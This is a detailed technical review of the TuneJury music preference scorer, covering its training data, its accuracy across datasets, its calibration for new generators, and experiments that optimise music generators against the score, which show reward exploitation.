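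| Source | Training pairs | Who judged | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 12,480 | More than 2,500 people recruited online | Which clip they preferred, or which clip a set of tags described better |
| SongEval | 2,491 | 16 trained musicians | One song at a time, on five axes |
| MusicPrefs | 2,012 | Crowd workers | Which clip had better fidelity and which was more musical, without seeing the prompt |
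| Music Arena | 571 | Visitors to the site | Which clip they preferred, for a prompt they had written |

For AIME, Grötschla and colleagues took 100 combinations of three tags, such as "pop, classical, percussion". Each combination had 13 ten-second clips, one from each of 12 generators and one real recording, which makes 78 possible pairs per combination. The survey used all 7,800 pairs twice, once to find which clip the listener preferred and once to find which clip the tags described better.

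Kim and colleagues use all 15,600 answers and describe AIME as having a single composite winner for each pair. But half of the answers concern only how well the music matches its tags, so roughly 36% of TuneJury's training labels are judgements of text alignment. Li and colleagues train a different predictor on the same four datasets but keep only the answers about musical quality.

The two AIME questions can have different winners for the same pair. TuneJury's input is the same for both questions, so its score must then get one of them wrong. If the two answers agree for a share q of the pairs, no score can match more than (1 + q)/2 of all the answers. If they agree for 70% of pairs, for example, the limit is 85%.

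MusicPrefs, the dataset from *Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, also has two answers per pair, one for musicality and one for fidelity, and they can favour different generators. MusicLDM came third of seven for musicality but sixth for fidelity. The researchers hid the prompts so that listeners wouldn't judge how well the clips followed them. Some of the prompts ask for bad recordings, including one for a beginner on the banjo "with poor audio quality". A generator that followed this request would probably lose on fidelity. TuneJury is nevertheless trained on these labels together with the prompts. When Kim and colleagues left the MusicPrefs prompts out, results on the external tests moved by no more than three points, some up and some down.

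The Music Arena votes are few, and they contribute even less because most are ties. Kim and colleagues removed every vote that also appears in CMI-RewardBench so that the benchmark would be a fair test. The benchmark contains only votes with a winner, so mostly ties were left. In the test set, 54 of the 74 remaining votes were ties. If the training set is similar, only about 150 of its 571 labels indicate a winner.

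### Easy pairs raise the average

Kim and colleagues tested TuneJury on pairs they had kept out of training. They also trained four other versions, each without one of the sources. The last column shows how well each of these versions did on the source left out of its training.

| Source | Test pairs | Accuracy | Accuracy without this source in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 1,560 | 67.4% | 62.5% |
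| MusicPrefs | 206 | 71.8% | 68.9% |
| Music Arena | 20 | 80.0% | 75.0% |
| SongEval | 249 | 90.8% | 81.5% |
| All | 2,035 | 70.9% | – |

The SongEval pairs are easier because, in both training and testing, the randomly paired songs had to differ by at least half a point in average rating. Even the version trained without SongEval gets 81.5% of these pairs right, a higher share than the full version gets on AIME or MusicPrefs.

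SongEval makes up 12% of the test pairs, and removing it lowers overall accuracy from 70.9% to 68.1%. Weighting all four sources equally would raise overall accuracy to 77.5%. The network is the same in each case, so overall accuracy depends heavily on the share of easy pairs. The 80% accuracy on Music Arena is based on only 20 pairs, 16 of them correct. The 1,340 Music Arena votes in CMI-RewardBench give a better estimate, 71.9%.

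The conflict between AIME's two questions may partly explain its low accuracy. The survey also had no option for a tie, so listeners had to choose a winner even when they heard no difference.

### Different training, similar accuracy

Kim and colleagues compared TuneJury with five other scorers on CMI-RewardBench. One of the benchmark's datasets, PAM, has 500 clips with human ratings. The same project also produced a scorer called PAM, which prompts an audio-language model to assess audio quality and doesn't need training on ratings.

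| Scorer | Human judgements used in training | Music Arena votes | CMI-Pref musicality choices | Rank correlation with PAM musicality ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SongEval scorer | Musicians' ratings of whole songs | 73.9% | 72.4% | 0.70 |
| CMI-RM | Separate choices for musicality and alignment, plus machine-made labels | 73.4% | 78.2% | 0.66 |
| TuneJury | The four sources above | 71.9% | 71.4% | 0.61 |
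| MuQ-Eval | Experts' ratings of clips | 67.6% | 66.0% | 0.50 |
| Audiobox Aesthetics | Ratings on four axes | 67.4% | 71.6% | 0.54 |
| PAM scorer | None | 67.1% | 66.4% | 0.61 |

CMI-RM has an advantage on CMI-Pref because it was trained on other pairs from that dataset. On Music Arena, the top three scorers are within two points of one another, although they were trained on answers to quite different questions. With 1,340 votes, each figure has a margin of error of about 2.4 points. *MuseCritic*, which counts ties as errors, reports 67.5% for TuneJury and 68.5% for Audiobox Aesthetics, the reverse of their order here. Small differences between scorers can therefore depend on the test procedure.

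Similar accuracy doesn't show that scorers measure the same thing. Two scorers that are each right on 72% of pairs could agree on as few as 44% of them. TuneJury and the SongEval scorer seem to treat jazz differently. The SongEval scorer rates jazz about a point below pop, but when Kim and colleagues scored the MTG-Jamendo collection with TuneJury, jazz was among the highest-scoring tags, and industrial and experimental music among the lowest. Someone filtering that collection would keep different recordings depending on the scorer.

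Scorers that measure different qualities can reach similar accuracy because raters often prefer the same clip on several questions. In CMI-Pref, the musicality and alignment choices agree in 82% of pairs. A scorer that measured only alignment and predicted those choices perfectly would therefore match about 82% of the musicality choices, more than any scorer in the table.

### How much could come from recognising the generator?

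TuneJury's average scores rank the 13 sources in AIME, including the real recordings, in almost the same order as listeners' choices do (rank correlation 0.98). Much of TuneJury's accuracy on individual pairs could therefore come from recognising the typical sound of each generator.

Grötschla and colleagues used the AIME preference answers to fit a Bradley–Terry strength for each generator. The strongest, Suno v3.5, has 1.18 and the weakest, AudioLDM 2 Large, has −1.37, so Suno should win about 93% of comparisons between the two. Averaged over all pairs of generators, these strengths give a rough estimate that someone who always picked the clip from the stronger generator, without listening, would match about 69% of the preference answers.

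TuneJury's 67.4% accuracy on AIME also includes the answers about tags, on which the generators seem to differ less. By the fitted strengths, the two Suno versions should win about 75% of their preference comparisons, but they win only 67% to 69% when both questions are combined. Always picking the stronger generator might therefore match around 64% of the answers, so recognising the generator could account for most of TuneJury's accuracy.

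A clip's generator is fairly easy to recognise. For MusicPrefs, Li and colleagues trained their predictor on targets that combined the rating of a clip's generator with an adjustment for one comparison. Its predictions correlated with these targets at up to 0.99, which would be hard to achieve without identifying the generator.

Relying on the generator can be reasonable, because better generators do make better clips, but it doesn't help a user choose the best of ten clips from one system. AIME, MusicPrefs and Music Arena always compare clips from different systems, so only SongEval's random pairs could include two clips from the same system. TuneJury's accuracy figures are therefore weak evidence of how well it chooses among clips from a single generator.

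### Fit to the prompt

Kim and colleagues trained a version of TuneJury on the prompts alone, and they treat its 51.5% accuracy as confirmation that the score depends mainly on the audio. But its accuracy had to be close to 50%, because it receives the same input for both clips in every pair and must give them the same score. In AIME, MusicPrefs and Music Arena, both clips have the same prompt. SongEval has no prompts, so the network receives a row of zeros in place of the text for every song. Any difference from 50% has to come from rounding or the way the program breaks ties. On SongEval, where the network receives neither text nor audio, its accuracy is still 51.8%.

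When the prompts are replaced with empty ones, so that TuneJury scores the audio alone, its choice changes on 169 of the 2,035 test pairs. It is right on 89 of these with prompts and 80 without, a difference that could easily be chance. On the benchmark's Music Arena votes, prompts add 25 correct choices out of 1,340.

This is a small effect, considering that about a third of the training labels are answers to a question about tags. One likely reason is that the network learned from too few different texts. AIME uses 100 tag combinations, MusicPrefs has 120 prompts and Music Arena contributes at most 571, for a total of fewer than 800. Another possible reason is that AIME's listeners usually picked the clip they liked more as the one that fit the tags.

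TuneJury's score has a rank correlation of 0.610 with PAM's musicality ratings but only 0.253 with its alignment ratings. Even the weaker correlation may partly reflect musicality, because people tend to give more musical clips higher alignment ratings.

Kim and colleagues point out that their labels can't show whether listeners cared less about the prompt or whether the embeddings make alignment with it harder to detect. If alignment is harder to detect, the network learns the part of each choice that depends on musicality and treats the rest as noise. Its score would then follow musicality closely and alignment loosely, even if listeners cared about both.

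AIME's two questions could help separate these explanations, because listeners answered both about the same pairs. If listeners usually picked the same winner for both questions, they hardly distinguished liking a clip from finding it a good match. If the winners often differed, researchers could train one head on each set of answers. If the two heads still gave nearly the same scores, that would suggest a problem with the features or the training.

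#### Subtracting the audio-only score

Kim and colleagues tried to isolate alignment by scoring each clip with its prompt, scoring it again with an empty prompt, and subtracting the second score from the first. If the empty-prompt score measured musicality, the difference should have measured alignment. But the difference had a correlation with human alignment ratings of −0.30 on PAM and 0.02 on MusicEval.

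The training method gives two reasons to expect this failure. Training on pairs that share a prompt leaves an arbitrary constant in the scores for each prompt, which distorts comparisons between clips with different prompts. Also, the empty prompt appeared during training only with SongEval songs, so removing the prompt might make the network score a clip more as SongEval's musicians would.

A comparison of four scores would avoid the first problem. If clip A was made from prompt p and clip B from prompt q, the test is

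[s(p, A) − s(p, B)] − [s(q, A) − s(q, B)].

The constants for the two prompts cancel, and so does any general difference in quality between the clips. If the network had learned to match text with audio, the result should usually be positive.

#### A new head trained on alignment ratings

To find out whether the embeddings contain information about alignment, Kim and colleagues trained new heads on human alignment ratings. PAM and MusicEval together have 913 clips with such ratings. On clips kept out of training, the predictions had a rank correlation of 0.630 with the ratings. General quality could explain much of this, so the researchers removed the part of each alignment rating that the clip's musicality rating predicts:

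residual = alignment − (0.667 × musicality + constant).

If one clip's musicality rating is a point higher than another's, its alignment rating should be about 0.667 higher. The residual is the difference between a clip's actual alignment rating and the one predicted from its musicality, so it is positive when the clip matches its prompt better than its musicality would suggest. A head trained to predict the residual from the embeddings reached a rank correlation of 0.444 on unseen clips, so the embeddings contain some information about alignment that TuneJury's score doesn't reflect. More labels would probably help, since the results were still improving when the rated clips ran out.

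But the new head may not work on other collections. When Kim and colleagues trained a head on PAM's alignment ratings and tested it on MusicEval's, the correlation was only 0.18. When they trained on MusicEval's and tested on PAM's, it was −0.41, so higher predictions tended to go with lower ratings. If some datasets or generators have higher residuals than others, a head can improve its predictions on the combined data by recognising which one a clip came from. The figure of 0.444 could therefore overstate how well the head would measure alignment in new music.

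### Real music in third place

PAM contains 100 clips of real music and 100 from each of four generators. Human raters gave real music the highest average score for musicality, but TuneJury ranked it third, below two versions of MusicGen and above AudioLDM 2 and MusicLDM. TuneJury did rank the four generators in the same order as the raters, though.

Kim and colleagues suggest two causes. One is that TuneJury had little opportunity to learn how real music compares with generated music. Only AIME includes real recordings, in 2,400 of its 15,600 comparisons, and those recordings come from just 100 tracks. AIME's real music, which Kim and colleagues describe as mostly amateur work, won about 59% of its test comparisons, a lower share than either version of Suno. Training on these labels would not teach a network to give real music a large advantage.

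The other suggested cause is that listeners' votes depend on things like genre and instruments, which PAM's musicality ratings are not meant to include. TuneJury's scores do vary with instrument. In OpenMIC, a collection of clips labelled by instrument, guitar, piano and violin clips average between −0.56 and −0.43, while voice, drum and synthesizer clips average between −1.53 and −1.10. Listeners could prefer the instruments in the higher-scoring group, or the recordings in that group could be better.

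Researchers could test the two explanations by asking new listeners only which they prefer, PAM's real clips or its MusicGen clips. If they preferred MusicGen, TuneJury would be predicting preference correctly, and preference would differ from rated musicality. If they preferred the real music, TuneJury's low ranking of it would be an error. Until this is tested, using a score cutoff to filter a collection of real and generated music is risky, because it might remove real recordings that people consider more musical than the generated ones it keeps.

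### New generators and a correction for each

TuneJury's training votes end in January 2026. On 799 Music Arena votes from February and March, its accuracy was 53.7%, close to chance. Four of the 11 generators in those months were not in its training data. In versions trained without Music Arena, switching to a different encoder, MuQ-MuLan, raised accuracy on these votes only slightly, from 53.9% to 56.7%.

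Part of the problem seems to be that TuneJury consistently scores some generators too high or too low. When voters rejected a clip from ACE-Step, one of the new generators, TuneJury scored that clip higher than the other 74% of the time. When voters chose a clip from MusicGen-medium, TuneJury scored the other clip higher 84% of the time. These figures exaggerate the problem because they cover only the votes that went against ACE-Step or in favour of MusicGen. If a generator loses most of its comparisons, even an excellent scorer will usually rank its clips lower and so miss most of its few wins.

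Kim and colleagues' correction, which they call anchor calibration, gives better evidence of the problem. They keep the network unchanged and subtract a constant β, the offset, from all the scores of each generator:

P(A beats B) = σ((s(A) − β of A's generator) − (s(B) − β of B's generator)).

They estimate the offsets from a small number of new votes, with one familiar generator, the anchor, fixed at β = 0. Suppose TuneJury gives an ACE-Step clip 0.9 and a clip from the anchor 0.5. Without correction, ACE-Step is predicted to win 60% of the time. If ACE-Step's offset is 0.7, the corrected scores are 0.2 and 0.5, and its predicted win rate falls to 43%.

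To test the method, Kim and colleagues used the 598 votes from February and March that involved at least one familiar generator. They estimated the offsets from votes in one half and measured accuracy on the other half. Accuracy rose from 55% to 57% with 10 votes, 58% with 30 and about 60% with 100. Retraining the whole head with 250 new votes reached only 57%. The correction helps somewhat even with few votes, but accuracy remains far below the 72% that TuneJury reached on the benchmark's older votes.

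The offsets did not improve accuracy on the next month's votes. On 397 votes from April, TuneJury was right 64% of the time without any correction. Accuracy was 61% with offsets estimated from 30 of the February and March votes, and 64% with offsets estimated from all 598. Even offsets estimated from April's own votes made no difference.

Kim and colleagues also argue that recent votes are harder to predict because the generators have become more alike in quality, noting that 35% of April's votes were ties or "both bad". Most of these were "both bad", which doesn't mean the clips were equally good. Among the other votes, ties made up about 13% in April, compared with 26% in the earlier Music Arena test sample before the benchmark's votes were removed. By this measure, voters found it easier to choose in April.

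### Why the offsets matter for the meaning of the score

In February and March, knowing which generator made a clip improved predictions of which clip would win, so the score did not capture everything voters responded to. Two clips with the same score but from different generators were not equally likely to win. TuneJury may have rewarded something in ACE-Step's sound that voters didn't care about, or missed faults that they noticed, but one number per generator isn't enough to tell which.

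With enough new votes, the correction also makes the ranking of generators depend mainly on those votes, and TuneJury's analysis of the audio has little influence. The best-fitting offsets make each generator's predicted number of wins equal its actual number, for the same reason that Bradley–Terry scores reproduce average win rates. The correction subtracts the same amount from every clip by a given generator, so it doesn't change their order and can't improve the choice among ten clips from one system.

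The April results give no sign that the offsets are stable, which would have suggested that TuneJury's scores for a generator are off by about the same amount everywhere. There were only 30 votes, so each of the 11 generators appeared about five times, and chance must explain some of the change. The prompts, the voters and the competing generators also changed between months, and an offset estimated against one set of opponents may not apply to another.

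Real recordings could have an offset of their own, which might correct their low ranking. Estimating it would require votes that compare real music with generated music, but Music Arena compares generators only with each other.

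## What happens when music is optimised for the score

The accuracy figures in earlier sections were measured on clips that generators made without using the score. Optimisation searches for the clips that score highest, and a clip can score highly because it is very good or because its score is too high. If overrated clips exist, a harder search finds more of them. Listening to music optimised for a score is therefore a tougher test of what the score measures than checking its accuracy on ordinary clips.

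### A perfect ranking that fails as a target

Suppose a generator has one setting, x, which controls the amount of treble. Some treble makes a dull recording clearer, but too much makes it harsh, so suppose quality is 2x − x². The score is quality plus 2x, so treble adds to the score separately from its effect on quality.

| Treble (x) | Quality | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.75 |
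| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1.5 | 0.75 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 |

If every clip in the training and test data has x between 0 and 1, the score orders every pair correctly, so its pairwise accuracy is 100%. A generator trained to maximise the score ends up at x = 2, where quality has fallen back to 0. From 1 to 2, the score rises while quality falls. This is reward exploitation, a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become unreliable once people make it a target.

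Whether optimisation does harm also depends on the method. Picking the highest-scoring of several clips is harmless if the generator never makes clips with x above 1, because the highest-scoring clip is then also the best. Methods that change the generator or its starting input can produce clips with x above 1.

### Distance from reference music

Kim and colleagues optimised music for TuneJury's score in three ways. They evaluated the results with automatic checks, not listener judgements. One check is the CLAP score, the similarity between a clip's CLAP embedding and that of its prompt. The others measure how far a set of generated clips is from a reference set, here the 706 recordings of the Song Describer Dataset.

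The usual distance is the Fréchet Audio Distance (FAD). It treats the embeddings of each set as a single bell-shaped cloud and compares the centres and spreads of the two clouds. Estimating the spread takes many clips, so for two of the experiments Kim and colleagues used the MAUVE Audio Divergence (MAD) instead. To calculate it, a program sorts the MERT embeddings of all the clips into clusters and counts what share of each set falls into each cluster. A formula called MAUVE then compares the two lists of shares. It gives 1 if they are identical and approaches 0 as they overlap less, and

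MAD = −ln(MAUVE).

A MAUVE of 0.5 gives a MAD of 0.69, and a MAUVE of 0.1 gives a MAD of 2.3. A lower MAD means that the generated music is closer to the reference.

*Aligning Text-to-Music Evaluation with Human Preferences*, which introduced MAD, compared how MAD and FAD ranked seven generators with the choices of crowd workers. MAD put 17 of the 21 pairs of generators in the same order as the crowd workers did, and FAD put 12 (Kendall rank correlations of 0.62 and 0.14). However, the paper tested how many clips MAD needs only down to 625 per set, whereas Kim and colleagues had 100 generated clips in most cases and 30 in one.

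Even an exact distance would measure resemblance to the reference recordings, not quality. A generator that played everything a little better than the reference musicians would also increase that distance.

### Picking the best of 32

In the first experiment, four generators each made 32 clips for each of 100 prompts, and TuneJury picked the highest-scoring clip for each prompt. The table compares a single clip with the best of 32. FAD appears twice because Kim and colleagues calculated it with two encoders.

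| Generator | TuneJury score | CLAP score | FAD, CLAP encoder | FAD, MERT encoder | MAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen-medium | 0.31 → 1.33 | 0.380 → 0.404 | 0.411 → 0.372 | 3.88 → 4.60 | 1.35 → 1.22 |
| MusicGen-large | 0.39 → 1.37 | 0.386 → 0.392 | 0.382 → 0.381 | 3.91 → 4.74 | 0.77 → 0.72 |
| AudioLDM 2 | −0.82 → 0.43 | 0.264 → 0.297 | 0.755 → 0.673 | 7.56 → 4.99 | 2.28 → 1.25 |
| ACE-Step | −0.75 → 1.21 | 0.139 → 0.204 | 0.725 → 0.581 | 6.36 → 3.88 | 4.96 → 2.83 |

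The rise in TuneJury's score is not evidence that the music improved, because adding candidates can never lower the highest score among them. The measures in the other columns could have improved or worsened, and all of them improved for AudioLDM 2 and ACE-Step, the two generators that started with low scores. The selected clips also became more varied, so TuneJury was not choosing the same kind of clip every time.

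For the two MusicGen models, FAD with the MERT encoder got worse while MAD, which uses the same encoder, improved slightly. The two can move in opposite directions because FAD depends on the centre and overall spread of the clips, while MAD depends on how the clips divide among clusters. Kim and colleagues recommend reporting all three distances, which is sensible, but readers still won't know which one to believe when they conflict.

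MAD also varies a lot. For MusicGen-medium, it rose from 1.35 for a single clip to 1.97 for the best of 4, then fell to 1.22 for the best of 32. For MusicGen-large, picking the better of two clips raised it from 0.77 to 1.25. Kim and colleagues give no margin of error. Some of the variation may be real, but it seems unlikely that light selection moves the music away from the reference and heavier selection brings it back. With 100 clips, changes of around half a point may be mostly noise.

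Ma and colleagues had earlier used their own reward model for the same kind of selection, but judged the picks with other scorers. The gains on those scorers levelled off as the number of candidates grew. Using separate scorers is a fairer check than scoring TuneJury's selections with TuneJury itself, though a bias shared by the reward model and the other scorers could still go undetected.

### Changing the starting noise

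Many music generators turn random noise into audio over a series of steps. In the second experiment, Kim and colleagues left the generator unchanged and adjusted the noise. They generated a clip in eight steps, scored it with TuneJury, calculated how small changes to the noise would change the score, and moved the noise in the direction that raised the score. They did this five times per clip. The method comes from an earlier system called DITTO.

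| Generator | TuneJury score | MAD | CLAP score | Prompts with a higher score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TangoFlux | −0.98 → 0.58 | 4.26 → 2.05 | 0.150 → 0.193 | 100 of 100 |
| Stable Audio Open Small | 0.16 → 0.40 | 1.07 → 1.57 | 0.196 → 0.189 | 19 of 30 |

TangoFlux's output moved closer to the reference music and to its prompts, while the output of Stable Audio Open Small moved away from both, which Kim and colleagues call the classic pattern of reward exploitation. They suggest that TangoFlux had more room to improve, and that Stable Audio Open Small, which already scored fairly well, could raise its score only by getting worse in other ways.

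The TangoFlux result is large, but the checks are not independent of the score. TuneJury takes CLAP and MERT embeddings as input, the CLAP score compares CLAP embeddings, and MAD uses MERT embeddings. A change in the noise that shifts these embeddings without improving the sound could therefore raise the TuneJury score and improve both checks. The reference set, the Song Describer Dataset, also has the highest average TuneJury score of the seven collections that Kim and colleagues scored, at 1.18. Raising the scores of a generator that starts near −1 would tend to bring its music closer to that set, whatever the score measures.

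The evidence of exploitation in Stable Audio Open Small is much weaker. The score rose for only 19 of 30 prompts, and if each score were equally likely to rise or fall, 19 or more would rise about 10% of the time. MAD rose by 0.5, about as much as it did for MusicGen-large after choosing between two clips, but this time there were only 30 clips. According to the reproducibility notes, the sign of the MAD change also depends on the version of the generator's software, so the increase is weak evidence.

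### Fine-tuning on the highest-scoring clips

The third experiment changed the generator itself. FluxAudio-S, a small model with 120 million parameters, made nine clips for each of the 100 prompts. Kim and colleagues kept the 90 of these 900 clips with the highest TuneJury scores and trained the model on only those for 5,000 steps. This method is called expert iteration. They tried three learning rates, which set how much each step changes the model, and repeated the whole procedure at the lowest one.

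| Version | TuneJury score | MAD | CLAP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.262 | 1.758 | 0.092 |
| Low learning rate | −0.096 | 2.051 | 0.111 |
| Medium learning rate | 0.107 | 2.041 | 0.120 |
| High learning rate | 0.154 | 2.427 | 0.116 |
| Low rate, second round | −0.222 | 2.594 | 0.114 |
| Low rate, third round | −0.427 | 2.736 | 0.111 |

One round of training raised the score by between 0.166 and 0.416, depending on the learning rate, but also increased the distance from the reference music. Kim and colleagues again describe this as reward exploitation. They argue that the objective causes the drift, because TuneJury scores each clip separately and nothing in the training penalises moving away from the reference.

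The score fell in the second round and was below its starting value by the third, while MAD kept rising. Exploitation would have pushed the score up, so the fall looks more like the damage caused by training a model repeatedly on a small sample of its own output.

That damage could also account for some or all of the drift in the first round. Kim and colleagues could have tested this by training a second copy of the model on 90 clips chosen at random, but they don't report this comparison. If MAD had risen by about the same amount, the drift would have come mostly from training on 90 homemade clips rather than from TuneJury's choices. The prompts were also the same for training and testing, so the gains in score may be smaller on new prompts.

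### Does exploitation show that the score measures preference?

Kim and colleagues call the exploitation "independent evidence" that TuneJury measures preference. They argue that the gap between its score and the other measures would not be so consistent if the score were random noise or a copy of MAD or the CLAP score.

They are right to rule out those two alternatives. If the scores were random, training on the highest-scoring clips would not raise the scores of new clips. If the scorer copied MAD, the distance would have improved along with the score.

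But a scorer could also measure something stable and irrelevant, such as the amount of violin. Training a generator on the 90 clips with the most violin would produce more violin, which would raise the score and move the music away from a reference set with a normal mix of instruments. The results would look just like those in the table, although nobody had asked listeners whether they like violins. The treble example works the same way. A rising score and a growing distance show that the optimiser found something that raises the score and isn't resemblance to the reference set, but they don't show that listeners prefer it.

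The pattern isn't very consistent either. The best-of-32 picks were closer to the reference by MAD on all four generators, and so was TangoFlux's output after its noise was changed. The evidence that TuneJury measures preference is its accuracy of around 71% on human choices it was not trained on. That accuracy was measured on ordinary clips and may not hold for optimised ones.

Only new human judgements can show whether listeners prefer the higher-scoring clips. By TuneJury's formula, the average gain of 1.56 on TangoFlux implies that listeners would choose the optimised clip over the original about 83% of the time, and the gain of 0.416 from fine-tuning FluxAudio-S implies about 60%. A few hundred blind comparisons for each would be enough to see whether these predictions are roughly right. If listeners preferred the original FluxAudio-S clips, the fine-tuning would have exploited flaws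 in the score. If they chose the tuned clips 60% of the time, the score would be right and the growing distance would be a false alarm.

### MR-FlowDPO: further from the reference, but preferred

*MR-FlowDPO* describes a case where the distance seems to have wrongly indicated a problem. Researchers at Meta and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem tuned two generators with three automatic scores, then had people listen to the results.

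The first score is CLAP similarity to the prompt, and the second is the production quality score from Audiobox Aesthetics. The third, called semantic consistency, is meant to capture musicality. It uses HuBERT, an encoder that the team retrained on music and whose features they sorted into 1,024 clusters. For each moment t of a clip, the encoder gives a probability p to each cluster c, and the score is

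average over t of log(highest p(c) at time t).

This measure is high when every moment of the music clearly belongs to some familiar type of sound. The researchers noticed that silence and noise can also score high, so they discarded clips that scored too high. In the treble example, the equivalent would be rejecting any clip with x above 1. Such a cutoff works when someone has already spotted the problem.

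The generator made 16 clips for each of 20,000 prompts. The team then looked for pairs in which one clip beat the other on all three scores, with a large lead on at least one. They trained the generator on 90,000 such pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes it more likely to produce clips like the winners and less likely to produce clips like the losers. During training, each prompt also stated the winner's three scores, and afterwards the team's prompts asked for very high scores.

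The table shows each tuned generator's net win rate (wins minus losses) against its own starting model in the 100-prompt listening test, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Question | Flow-400M | MelodyFlow-1B |
|---|---|---|
| Overall preference | 25 ± 12 | 17 ± 10 |
| Audio quality | 12 ± 12 | 43 ± 11 |
| Fit to the prompt | 24 ± 12 | 2 ± 9 |
| Musicality | 20 ± 12 | 17 ± 10 |

Listeners preferred both tuned generators overall, but FAD on the MusicCaps benchmark rose from 2.7 to 6.5 for the first generator and from 5.0 to 11.3 for the second. Many MusicCaps recordings are of poor quality, so cleaner music might have a higher FAD against them. But FAD also rose on a private set of high-quality tracks, from 0.8 to 1.8 for the first generator and from 1.7 to 2.7 for the second. By the standard that Kim and colleagues applied to FluxAudio-S, this would count as exploitation, despite the listeners'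 preference.

The automatic scores didn't predict the size of listeners' preferences very well. Predicted production quality rose by about the same amount for both generators (1.0 and 1.1 points), but the net win rate for audio quality was 12 for one and 43 for the other. For the first generator, CLAP similarity on MusicCaps fell slightly, from 0.29 to 0.28, even though listeners thought the tuned clips matched their prompts better.

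Tuning made the first generator's tempo steadier. The researchers estimated the tempo in successive windows of about three seconds and calculated how much it varied within a clip. On the private test set, the standard deviation fell from 7.8 to 6.0 beats per minute. When they replaced semantic consistency with Audiobox's content enjoyment score, predicted enjoyment rose further, but the standard deviation was 8.2, higher than before tuning. This suggests that a generator can raise the enjoyment score while its rhythm gets worse. However, nobody listened to that version, and some of the tempo variation could be errors in the estimates.

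The team also trained a model on 32,000 pairs labelled by people, and it did about as well as one trained on the same number of automatically labelled pairs. But they judged both models with automatic measures, including two of the scores used to make the automatic labels, so listeners might have preferred the model trained on people's labels.

### A challenge entry trained with TuneJury

The clearest example of a generator picking up a specific unwanted feature comes from *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards* (Kim, Lee et al., 2026), a paper by TuneJury's developers and their colleagues. They trained FluxAudio-S from scratch for an instrumental music competition. They used software to remove the singing from the training recordings, and gave the generator each clip's TuneJury score as an extra input so that they could later request high scores.

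The team first calculated the scores from the full recordings, including the singing. The generator then started adding voice-like sounds to instrumental music. TuneJury's scores had partly depended on whether there was singing, and vocal-removal software usually leaves faint traces of the voice, so the generator probably learned to associate those traces with high scores. Its output's FAD from instrumental music was 0.515, compared with 0.337 for a generator trained on scores of the instrumental versions. Even after switching to those scores, the team ran the finished clips through vocal-removal software three times.

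After a round of expert iteration, the corrected generator's score rose from 0.03 to 0.52 and its FAD fell from 0.468 to 0.432. Its music had moved closer to the reference recordings, whereas in the earlier experiment with the same architecture it had moved further away. Two changes to the procedure helped. The team chose clips by CLAP similarity as well as TuneJury score, and mixed the 64 winners into about 535,000 clips of real music before training. That music came from the same collection as the reference recordings, which would help keep FAD low.

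The contribution of the chosen clips is less clear. Even with each clip repeated five times, they made up less than 0.1% of the mixture. The generator trained on the mixture for 30,000 steps, then briefly on top-scoring clips alone. Part of the improvement could have come from the extra training on real music, and the paper doesn't include a version trained for equally long without the chosen clips.

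Hsieh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge*, ranked the 16 submissions by FAD, CLAP score and an audio-language model's judgement of whether the requested genre, instrument and mood were present. The TuneJury entry was designed to please listeners, but none of these measures was meant to capture preference. It came eighth, and only six finalists went on to the listening test, so it was not tested with listeners.

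Such a ranking can differ greatly from listeners' ratings, as the finalists' results show. Two finalists had almost the same automatic results. Their FADs were 0.51 and 0.56, and both had a CLAP score of 0.31 and a concept score of 0.80. The 35 listeners gave one an average of 3.3 out of 5, the highest of any finalist, and the other 2.0, the lowest. MusicGen-small, which the organisers included for comparison, had a slightly worse FAD than either but averaged 3.5 with listeners.

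### SMART: higher enjoyment, then less variety

*SMART* offers the most direct check, because its listeners answered nearly the same question as the raters behind the score. The generator produces piano music as MIDI, a list of notes with their timing and loudness, and the score is Audiobox's content enjoyment prediction for the rendered audio. The generator produced eight pieces for each prompt, and training made the ones that scored above the group's average more likely. Training included the usual penalty for straying from the original model and took 50 minutes on one graphics card.

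The researchers compared 1,000 pieces from before and after tuning. The tuned generator wrote more notes, played more of them at the same time, and left almost no beats empty. It used a wider range of pitches, with more low notes. It also played more softly and varied the loudness more. When the researchers listened, they mainly noticed fewer pauses and more dynamics.

Fourteen people from a computer science department then rated ten-second excerpts for enjoyment, from 1 to 10, without knowing which generator had made them. The original generator's excerpts averaged about 4.1, and the tuned generator's averaged 1.2 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 1.8. The listeners' ratings therefore changed in the same direction as the score. The interval accounts for differences between listeners, but the published statistical model has no term for differences between excerpts. With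 only 15 prompts, another set might have given a noticeably different result.

Some of the gain may also have come from producing fewer empty or nearly empty pieces. The original generator sometimes wrote very few notes or none, and the researchers dropped ratings for four prompts where its output was silent. Tuning on a score that did little more than penalise empty music would have improved the remaining sparse outputs. The tuned pieces often had higher predicted enjoyment than recordings by professional pianists, which the researchers attributed to the limits of the score rather than the quality of the music.

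They also trained for 1,000 rounds instead of 200 and, in the most extreme run, removed the penalty for straying. Predicted enjoyment rose further, but the pieces became much more alike. Branwen's GPT-2 generator had a similar but more severe problem and ended up repeating single notes. Nobody rated the pieces from these longer runs, and a test like the first one might not have revealed the problem. Each piece could sound pleasant for ten seconds, and a listener would have to hear several in a row to notice that they were nearly the same.

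## How to test what a music score responds to

Training a generator can expose a hidden feature, as it did when TuneJury's bias toward singing showed up in instrumental music, but direct tests are faster. These tests have to treat the listeners and the trained model separately. Researchers can't change what the listeners heard when they voted, but they can run the model on any audio as often as they like.

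### When votes can't separate two features

Suppose researchers want to know how much voters cared about loudness and how much about brightness, the amount of treble. They fit a regression that predicts the votes from both. If the louder clip in every pair was also brighter by the same amount, a weight of 1 on loudness and 0 on brightness would predict the same votes as 0 on loudness and 1 on brightness, or 0.5 on each. The regression couldn't separate the two effects, even with more votes on such pairs.

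Usually the two features don't match perfectly, so the regression can estimate a weight for each, but imprecisely. If the features have a correlation of r, the variance of each estimated weight is 1/(1 − r²) times what it would be if they were uncorrelated. This formula is exact for ordinary linear regression and approximate for logistic regression.

| Correlation between the features | Variance of each weight, compared with no correlation |
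|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.3 times |
| 0.85 | 3.6 times |
| 0.95 | 10.3 times |
| 0.99 | 50.3 times |

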